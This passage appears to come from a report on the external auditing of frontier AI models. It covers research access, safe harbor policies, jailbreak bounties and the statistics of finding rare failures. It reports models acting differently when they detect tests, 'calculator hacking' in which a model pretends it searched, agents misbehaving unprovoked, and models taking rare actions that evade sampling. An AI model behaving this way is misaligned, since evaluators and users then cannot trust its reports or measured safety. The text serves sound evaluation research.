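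Anthropic has an External Researcher Access Program for safety and alignment research. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, in 2025 it received thousands of applications a month and considered them monthly. The programme offered free credits but no access to unreleased models.

Scientists who use AI for other research can get much more. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, fifty times OpenAI's $1,000 maximum for safety research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes a $250 million OpenAI initiative for scientific projects, including free use of ChatGPT's advanced features for 100,000 researchers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the $250 million is the total for an initiative rather than the limit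 on one grant, and some safety researchers may qualify for the science programmes. But both companies can evidently run large donation schemes for outsiders. OpenAI's $1,000 limit is a choice about priorities, and raising it tenfold would cost the company little.

### How testing can break the rules

Auditors have to make dangerous requests to test whether a model refuses them. Usage policies forbid many of these requests, and developers who monitor for misuse can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal. Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company could throttle, suspend or terminate the access of anyone who broke the rules.

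Research grants from Anthropic's AI for Science programme don't exempt red-teamers from having their accounts flagged. The programme's terms call their work crucial, but Anthropic still acts whenever an organisation's prompts reach its thresholds for the rate of violations. This rule suits safeguard auditors poorly, because nearly everything they send may be a violation. Anthropic also recommends that a research programme with many members share one account, so a few red-teamers could put their colleagues' access at risk.

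OpenAI likewise holds researchers to its usage policies and tells those who believe it suspended them in error to appeal. A researcher suspended during a test still loses days of testing, even if the appeal succeeds.

Safeguards also limit what an auditor can measure. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.2 block many biology and cyber-security queries or pass them to less capable Opus models. This is a sensible protection for the public, but an outsider who gives Fable 5.2 a biology test may be grading another model's answers. With ordinary access, an auditor can test how well the safeguards work but can't reliably measure the model's dangerous capabilities. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Some auditors may qualify, though they would again depend on the developer's approval.

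### The safe harbor proposal

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI developers voluntarily commit to protecting good-faith research. Researchers who followed agreed rules would not have to fear legal action or the loss of their accounts. Longpre and colleagues, who worked in AI, security and law, had experienced the effects of existing policies themselves. They worried that AI companies would limit outside research to avoid bad headlines and lawsuits, as social media companies had done.

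*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* compared the policies of seven developers, whose models then included GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 2. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on the paper, calls those policies "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers had to wait for access programmes that often didn't respond, or risk losing their accounts. Several companies already protected people who reported security holes, such as a way into a customer database, but not people who researched harmful or biased outputs, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's article of the same name as the paper. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

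The proposal was also meant to change who does the testing. When companies choose their own testers, they can favour people who share their outlook. In a talk also titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said researchers had lost accounts at many companies, and some feared hurting their chances of being hired there.

It is hard to know how much research these fears prevented, because researchers don't usually publish studies they decided not to do. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of abandoned or avoided research would help the case for legal protection. That suggests advocates had fewer documented cases than they wanted.

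The clearest progress since then came in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other firms, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research and to exempt such research from terms of service that would interfere with it. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* limits the promise to systems the organisation owns or controls and to research reported while its programme is active. The text closely matches what the 2024 proposal asked for, but it protects researchers only where a developer has adopted it.

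Anthropic and OpenAI themselves still offer ordinary researchers much less than that. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws in the company's information systems and excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. OpenAI's appeals process helps only after a suspension. Anthropic's verification programmes come closer, since they give approved users permission in advance, but Anthropic decides whom to approve.

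### Why developers can recognise a test

Whether or not auditors have permission, nearly everything they send to a proprietary model passes through servers the developer runs or controls. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that discussions of access have focused on developers' secrets and neglected evaluators'. Developers want to protect their weights and training methods, but evaluators also have reason to protect their test questions, methods and scoring.

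If a developer logs test questions and they later enter its training data, even by accident, the model may do well on the test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark whose organisers tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld their fully private set. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves if they leak.

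By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Auditors have to trust the company not to train on this data. Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 with no retention, and it plans a system that runs automated monitoring on data stored with the customer. If auditors qualified for either, they would have less reason to worry about what happens to their queries afterwards, though Anthropic's servers would still process each query as it came in.

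A developer can also work out that someone is testing its model. The account may carry the name of a known research group, and thousands of similar questions in one afternoon don't look like ordinary use. Applicants for research credits have to describe their plans in advance. A developer acting in bad faith could then adjust its safeguards for that account. Bucknall and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial incentive to show evaluators one version of a model and sell another, though they don't report catching a company doing this. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design, so that evaluators and customers could check they were using the same one.

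An auditor who pays list price through an inconspicuous account has more privacy than one who uses a grant. But if monitoring flags the account and the auditor has no agreement with the developer, the developer is more likely to mistake the auditor for an attacker and close the account.

### Bug bounties as a way to buy testing

A bug bounty removes that dilemma for one kind of test. The developer sets the rules, invites outsiders to attack a system and pays those who succeed. Software companies have used bounties for years, but success is harder to define for an AI model. At the Stanford workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence argued that AI systems are harder to evaluate than software because they are probabilistic. An attack on a software flaw usually works every time, whereas a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty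 company Bugcrowd, thought that searching for flaws in AI systems was very similar to searching for them in software.

Developers have dealt with the problem by offering prizes for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer every question on a fixed list of forbidden questions. Anthropic used this standard to test a safeguard it calls Constitutional Classifiers. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That figure came from automated tests. To test the system against people actively trying to break it, Anthropic ran a bounty for about two months and then, in February 2025, a week-long public challenge.

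Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents built on 22 models break their rules, and shared a prize pool.

| Event | Rewards | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty on a prototype | Up to $15,000 | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours (estimated) | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge | $55,000 paid | 339 people, about 3,700 hours (estimated) | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
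| Gray Swan's contest | About $170,000 | Nearly 2,000 people, 1.8 million attempts | More than 60,000 successful attacks |

In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that defeated the biology and chemistry safeguards of its ChatGPT agent, and later made the same offer for GPT-5. Participants had to use one method to get the model to answer ten questions. OpenAI invited some participants and selected others from applications, and required them all to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

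Anthropic's two events show that a good result for one version of a system may say little about the next. The prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but it refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic revised it before the public challenge, and participants defeated the revised system within a week. The revision may not be the whole explanation, because other things had also changed, including the questions and the number of people, but anyone who judged the later system by the earlier result would still have been too confident.

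### What an unclaimed bounty is worth

A bounty costs the developer little because failed attempts go unpaid. In the public challenge, Anthropic paid about $15 per hour of effort. In the earlier bounty, a single full reward divided by all the hours worked would have come to $5 per hour. Few experienced security researchers would take a regular job at those rates.

Suppose that a participant values an hour at *c* dollars, that the reward is *R*, and that the chance of winning it in the next hour is *q*. If money is the only motive, it is worth continuing as long as

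*q* × *R* > *c*

If each hour of searching costs a participant $50 and the reward is $15,000, the participant should stop once the chance of success in the next hour falls below 1 in 300. A reward of $25,000 lowers that threshold to 1 in 500. To cover a search that takes 5,000 hours on average, the developer would have to offer $250,000. Rewarding only the first success makes participation less worthwhile, because participants may spend days learning about the system and then lose to someone faster.

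People evidently don't follow this rule strictly. Some take part out of curiosity or for their reputation, and others overestimate their chances, so bounties attract more work than the money alone would. But the rule explains why a prize can go unclaimed even when the safeguards are weak. Participants stop once the easy methods have failed and the harder ones cost more than they are likely to earn. A criminal group or a hostile state may value success at far more than $25,000 and would keep going.

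The strength of an unclaimed bounty as evidence therefore depends on how much effort people put into winning it. A failed weekend attempt by twenty invited people means little, while three thousand hours of failed attempts by skilled participants means considerably more. Developers who announce that nobody won should also publish how many people took part, how experienced they were, how long they spent, how many attempts they made and how close they came. Anthropic's estimates of hours are useful for this reason, even if they are rough.

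When a developer pays a bounty only for the first success, the search may end there, and nobody learns how many other methods would work. Gray Swan's contest kept people working after the first success, which made it possible to compare models and see which kinds of failure were common. Its prize money came to roughly ten cents per attempt.

Bounties work best on safeguards that many people can attack at once. They bring in people with unusual skills whom no audit firm would have thought to hire. Participants also have permission to try attacks that might otherwise get their accounts banned, and a successful attack gives the developer a specific flaw to fix.

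Bug bounties cover little of what an auditor would want to know. Most concern models that customers can already use, since a company is unlikely to show an unreleased model to hundreds of outsiders. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet deployed, but participants attacked them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already public. A jailbreak also doesn't show how dangerous a model is, because the model can answer a forbidden question badly. Measuring what it could help someone do requires experts, controlled tasks and, ideally, a version without refusals.

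Bounty hunters also look for failures they can cause on purpose. They have little reason to study how often an agent misbehaves without being provoked, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. No prize includes access to incident logs, internal monitoring or the reasons for a release decision. The developer chooses the target, judges the entries and, where participants have signed a non-disclosure agreement, largely controls what the public learns.

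## How many queries it takes to find a rare failure

Bounty hunters try to make a model fail, but an auditor who wants to know how often it fails without provocation has to run it many times and count the failures. Rarer failures take more runs to find, and in the simplest case a short formula gives the number needed.

### The basic formula

Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* on each query, and that the outcome of one query has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single query goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* queries all go well is

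(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The audit's detection power, the probability that it finds a flaw that is really there, is one minus this number. An auditor who accepts a chance δ of missing the flaw needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, gives

*n* ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ *p*

For 95% detection power, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. For 99% it is about 4.6.

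| Failure rate | Queries for 95% detection | Queries for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many queries to find, but raising the chance of finding it from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some models, when told to, can take an action so rarely that a 99% chance of detecting it would require at least 460,000 samples.

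If *n* queries produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30,000 queries without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000.

An experiment in *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can fail many times in a row on a problem it sometimes solves. The researchers gave the model Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of 60 competition mathematics problems, and it failed every attempt on 25 of them. By the rule of three, its success rate on each of those 25 could still have been as high as 2.3%. When the researchers repeated the test with the same model, it solved seven of the 25, once each.

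Measuring a failure rate takes far more queries than finding one failure. Ten failures in 10,000 queries are consistent with any true rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The number of failures in a sample varies by roughly its square root, so an auditor needs to see about 100 failures to estimate the rate to within 20%. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million queries, compared with 30,000 to find one failure. For this reason, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes plain sampling as a prohibitively expensive way to measure whether a model is 99.9% or 99.999% reliable.

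### A small sample against a day of traffic

People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If a service answers one billion queries a day and fails on one in a million, its users will encounter the failure about 1,000 times a day, or once every minute and a half. An auditor who sends 30,000 queries has about a 3% chance of seeing it at least once.

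To reach 95%, the auditor would need three million queries, which the service's users send in a little over four minutes.

The cost of 30,000 queries depends on what each query is. At one cent each, roughly the batch price of a short question and answer on Claude Fable 5.2, they cost $300. If each is a ten-dollar agent task, the total is $300,000. Ten dollars is about two to four times the cost of the 50-call run described earlier, but it may be too little for agents that work for days, as OpenAI's did in the ExploitGym experiments.

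An auditor with a modest budget can afford to search for even a one-in-a-million failure if it shows up in short answers, since three million queries at one cent each cost $30,000. The same search with agent tasks would cost $30 million, more than three times METR's reported budget for 2025.

An auditor also has to specify the unit of the failure rate, such as per action or per task. If an agent goes wrong in one of every 100,000 actions and takes 50 actions per task, about one task in 2,000 contains a failure, assuming the actions are independent. The auditor then needs 6,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, at a cost of $60,000. Someone who mistook the per-action rate for a per-task rate would budget $3 million.

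### Dependent samples

The formula assumes that every query is independent, but audits often send the same prompts many times. Suppose a model is vulnerable to one prompt in 1,000 and fails one time in ten when it receives such a prompt, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An auditor who sends 30,000 different prompts once each has a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An auditor who uses the same number of queries to send 300 prompts 100 times each has only about a 26% chance, because that is the probability that the 300 include a vulnerable prompt.

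Real models vary from prompt to prompt by much more than this. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test, and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about one time in a million with the original wording and 19% of the time with the rewording most likely to get one.

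Repeating a prompt can still reveal failures that asking once would miss. Angell and colleagues also compared each model's single most likely answer to 313 harmful requests with 10,000 random samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its samples was harmful for 74%. Repeating prompts therefore makes sense for an auditor who has few of them or is concerned about users who keep resending the same request. Otherwise, it is better to spread the budget over as many different prompts as possible.

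When repetition is unavoidable, the auditor should at least widen the margin of error. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, does this by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs when it calculates confidence intervals. Dependence is harder to account for when agents can communicate. About 1,200 of OpenAI's ExploitGym agents shared messages and methods, so they can't be treated as 1,200 independent trials.

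### Test prompts unlike real use

In the formula, *p* is the failure rate on the auditor's prompts, and users may send a different mixture. If a model fails only in long conversations about tax and the test set has none, the auditor won't find the failure even with a million queries.

The model may also behave differently in tests because they don't look like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the conversations from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real users. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about human oversight of it in 62–76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use.

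Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose replaying real conversations instead. They take a user's conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the failure rate in these replies to forecast the rate after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

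Forecasts can also be badly wrong. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the live product. More queries would not have helped, because a larger sample from the same simulation would have had the same bias.

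Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's user conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. This is useful to an auditor with black-box access, since 100,000 short replies cost around $1,000. But Williams and colleagues checked the method only against ChatGPT traffic, and old chat logs are probably a poor guide to what agents do. Replaying conversations also doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to find a rare failure. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them.

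### When false alarms outnumber real failures

Auditors usually have another model grade the outputs, because 30,000 are too many for people to read carefully. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the grader flags 90% of real failures but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. On average, 30,000 outputs would contain three real failures. The grader would catch 2.7 of them and raise about 300 false alarms.

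The flagged rate is therefore about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the general rule: for rare events, the relative error is roughly the false-alarm rate divided by the true rate. A better grader helps, but it has to be extremely good before most of its flags are real:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 30,000 outputs | Real failures caught | Share of flags that are real |
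|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2.7 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 3 | 2.7 | 47% |

Statisticians have a standard correction for this, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. If *s* is the share of real failures that the grader flags and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then

flagged rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

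*p* = (flagged rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

With exact figures this recovers the true rate. With real samples it often can't. The number of false alarms in 30,000 outputs varies by about 17 from one sample to the next, simply by chance, which hides a signal of 2.7. For the signal to be twice as large as this noise, the auditor would need about

*n* ≈ 4*f* ÷ (*p* × (*s* − *f*))²

which here comes to five million queries. With a perfect grader, 30,000 would have been enough to find a failure. The dependence on *p* is also worse, because a failure ten times as rare now takes a hundred times as many queries.

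The correction also requires the auditor to know *f* very precisely. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the grader's error rates from a set of outputs that people have also labelled. If people label 1,000 harmless outputs and the grader wrongly flags ten of them, its false-alarm rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The width of that range is more than a hundred times the failure rate the auditor wants to measure.

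A more practical solution is to have people check everything the grader flags. They can read three hundred short answers in a few hours, but three hundred agent transcripts as long as those the Hugging Face investigators dealt with would run to hundreds of millions of tokens. For agents, it helps to define failures that ordinary software can recognise, such as opening a forbidden file. *ScopeBench* counts such violations separately as a lower bound, because its AI judge flags too much.

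Graders can also miss too many failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked agents handling customer transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure. If a grader misses four failures in five at random, the auditor needs five times as many queries, or 150,000 instead of 30,000. If it can't recognise a certain kind of failure, no number of queries is enough. When such a judge reports a rate of 0%, the correction can't estimate the true rate, and only human labels can show how high it might be.

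False alarms also arise when auditors compare two versions of a model. Xu and colleagues gave an unchanged model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, allowing one attempt per problem each time. Its result changed on 7.5% of them, which looked like six gains and nine losses in ability. An auditor checking whether an update has made a model worse should first test the old version twice to see how much its results vary between runs.

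### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

An auditor who records only whether each output was a failure learns very little from a run with no failures. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries looks the same in that record as one that never does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, takes the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, and extrapolates from them to the worst prompt in a much larger set.

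Researchers have found that the highest probability of a harmful answer among a set of prompts often grows predictably as the number of prompts increases. If the probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if that continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

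Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

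A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without the forecast, an auditor who had seen no failures would have little idea what to expect from a hundred times as many prompts.

The savings are smaller for auditors with black-box access. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the probabilities the model assigned to each word. An auditor who sees only outputs has to estimate it by sampling the model's answers repeatedly. In a smaller experiment that did this, they sampled each prompt at least 100 times. At 100 samples per prompt, a test set of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 queries. They suggest reducing the number of queries by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the worst.

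Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can fail in two ways. The regular growth may not continue beyond the sample, or the sample may lack a rare kind of prompt that is far more dangerous than the rest. If one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's refusals, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of them, while ten billion user prompts will include about a hundred. The scores of the ordinary prompts would not reveal that these rare prompts exist.

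Schwarzer and Niekum found such errors in practice. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues had assumed that test prompts and user prompts come from the same source, and tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. An auditor who extrapolates from 1,000 prompts to a billion assumes the pattern holds for another thousandfold increase.

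### Adaptive sampling

An auditor can use early results to decide what to ask next, instead of extrapolating from them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this through an ordinary API. The failure studied is a runaway answer, usually one of 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes computing power.

The RareTrap method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers. It then makes 900 small changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer is at least as long as the shortest of the 100. It keeps the top tenth of the resulting set and repeats the process until enough answers pass the length limit. Each round reaches answers about ten times as rare, so multiplying the fractions from each round gives the probability of the failure.

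With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, about one answer in 10 exceeded 878 tokens, one in 100 exceeded 1,719 and one in 1,000 exceeded 8,118. About a third of that last group exceeded 20,000 tokens, so the estimated failure rate after 3,700 queries was about 1 in 3,000.

With 3,700 random prompts, an auditor using plain sampling would have had about a 70% chance of seeing at least one runaway answer, but would have seen far too few to estimate the rate. The method's advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer, because a failure that is ten times rarer takes 900 more queries to find instead of ten times as many. If that pattern holds, a one-in-a-million failure would take about 5,500 queries instead of three million. Eshra and colleagues' estimates agreed with plain sampling in the four cases they compared, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates.

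The method also needs a failure that comes in degrees. An answer of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, so the search can use the shorter answer to find the longer one. A failure that either happens or doesn't, such as an agent leaking a password, may offer no such intermediate steps. The rates also differ from those that users would experience, because the prompts are odd strings of tokens generated from the vocabulary of a small open model. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates for open models by a factor of up to 100.

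Other methods use access to the model's internals to guide the sampling. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweight the answers to correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a certain answer, that answer counts for a thousandth. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires the model's weights. It also becomes unreliable if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, because a few heavily weighted answers then dominate the estimate (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered and devote more of the sampling to half-finished answers that seem to be heading for failure, which they identify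 using the model's internal values.

### Fairness audits with fewer queries

Some audits measure a difference between groups instead of looking for rare events. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model ranks examples equally well for two groups of people. For each group, it measures the probability that the model scores a random positive example, such as a hateful comment, above a random negative one. The fairness gap is the difference between the two probabilities.

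The method trains two small models to imitate the answers that the audited model has given so far. One is trained to have the largest gap consistent with those answers and the other the smallest, so the true gap should lie between them. The auditor then queries the audited model on the examples where the small models disagree most, retrains the small models with the new answers, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

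Hartmann and colleagues first tried this on a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately trained to be biased. The method took 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups took 5,956, about 41 times as many. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's occupations from short biographies, and compared the results for men and women. The method took 340 queries instead of 1,748, about a fifth as many. With a looser target of 0.05, it took 148 instead of 212.

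The fivefold figure is probably the better guide for auditors, since it comes from a commercial model with no artificial bias. On that model, the method still did worse than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the range as a guarantee because the small models were so unlike GPT-4.1-mini. The auditor also needs a large set of examples with known correct answers and group membership, which may cost far more than the queries.

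Retraining two models after every batch also takes a lot of GPU time. At one cent per query, the method saves about $58 on the hate-speech classifier and $14 on GPT-4.1-mini, and the extra computing could easily cost more than that. The method makes more sense when queries are expensive or rate limits are tight.

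## How findings grow with testing effort

Random sampling shows how often a model fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Red-teamers and capability evaluators search deliberately, dropping what isn't working and building on what is, so their hundredth attempt is usually better than their first. The sample-size formula doesn't fit this kind of search because the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next.

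An effort curve describes it better. The curve plots what testers have found, or what score a model has reached, against the attempts, tokens or hours they have used. In a simple version, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount:

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(effort)

If *b* is 10 percentage points, going from one million tokens to ten million adds 10 points for nine million extra tokens. The next 10 points require another 90 million tokens. Real curves may start late or flatten out, and an auditor can't tell in advance where either will happen.

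In 2024, several research groups showed that the share of problems a model solved at least once kept rising as they sampled hundreds or thousands of answers per problem. Today's agents can work for hours and correct their own mistakes within one attempt, so newer studies mostly measure effort in tokens instead of answers.

### Expert hours needed to defeat safeguards

For safeguards, the most useful measure of effort is the time a skilled attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the Institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. For the later one, they needed a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

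The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. A one-hour test would have found the jailbreak in the earlier system but probably missed the one in the later system.

Suppose a search for a jailbreak takes seven hours on average and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. One hour of testing would then have a 13% chance of finding the jailbreak and an eight-hour day a 68% chance, while a 95% chance would take 21 hours. If safeguards again became 40 times harder to defeat, a 95% chance would take 840 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person. Real experts learn as they go, so the chance isn't constant, and the Institute's figures come from one comparison of two systems. But an auditor who sets aside a fixed number of days for this work may find within a year that they are far too few.

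The time a jailbreak takes also depends on what the attacker wants. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the Institute gives aggregate figures of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. An auditor with five hours could make one serious attempt on the biology safeguards or thirty short attempts on others, and the two approaches would give very different impressions of the same product.

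Public competitions provide far more attempts. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, about one attempt in 30 succeeded. Ordinary users would encounter most of the failures discussed in the previous section thousands of times less often. The contest's 60,000 successes represent fewer than 60,000 different weaknesses, since participants presumably reused methods that worked. The number of distinct methods almost certainly grew more slowly than the number of successes. If organisers published both counts over time, readers could see whether new methods were becoming harder to find.

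The UK AI Security Institute used attacks from the competition to check whether more capable models resist them better. It found almost no relationship, with differences in a standard capability score accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Robustness depended more on how much work a company had put into its defences. An auditor therefore can't assume that a more capable successor is safer, and has to repeat the search.

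Hours of effort are hard to compare between these exercises because the systems, the questions and the people were all different. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent about 3,700 hours and produced one universal jailbreak, while the Institute's experts needed a little over seven hours for theirs. An hour from a specialist is probably worth many from an average contestant.

### Token limits and capability scores

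Capability tests usually limit the tokens, turns or time a model can use. When a model reaches the limit, the evaluator records a failure, whether the model was incapable of the task or halfway to a solution.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models from May 2025 to March 2026 between five and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit another. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in half of those attempts it learned after each submission whether the answer was right.

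| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |
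| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in the limit. TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points looks negligible only because the limit rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. Extrapolating from such a small increase is risky. The FrontierMath figure is also rough, because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied by 11 points across models.

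Using more tokens on HealthBench made almost no difference to the results, so an auditor with a tiny token budget would have learned nearly as much from this benchmark as the Institute did.

Results from hacking tests were very different. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, on which ten models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Every model was still improving at that limit. In a longer exercise called The Last Ones, a model has up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated network in 32 steps. Of the five models tested, the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, stopped improving before the limit. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the end of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model can't do the task or that it has little left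 to do.

At the cost per token of the 50-call run described earlier, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost up to $16,000 with a limit of 50 million tokens, or up to about $800 with the limit of 2.5 million that the Institute has used in other tests. An auditor with $1,000 could afford only the lower limit.

The shortfall varies by model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving with larger budgets. An auditor who keeps the same limit from year to year will therefore tend to underestimate new models more than old ones, and so underestimate progress. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Token savings were less regular, so auditors can't rely on better models to need far fewer tokens for the same test.

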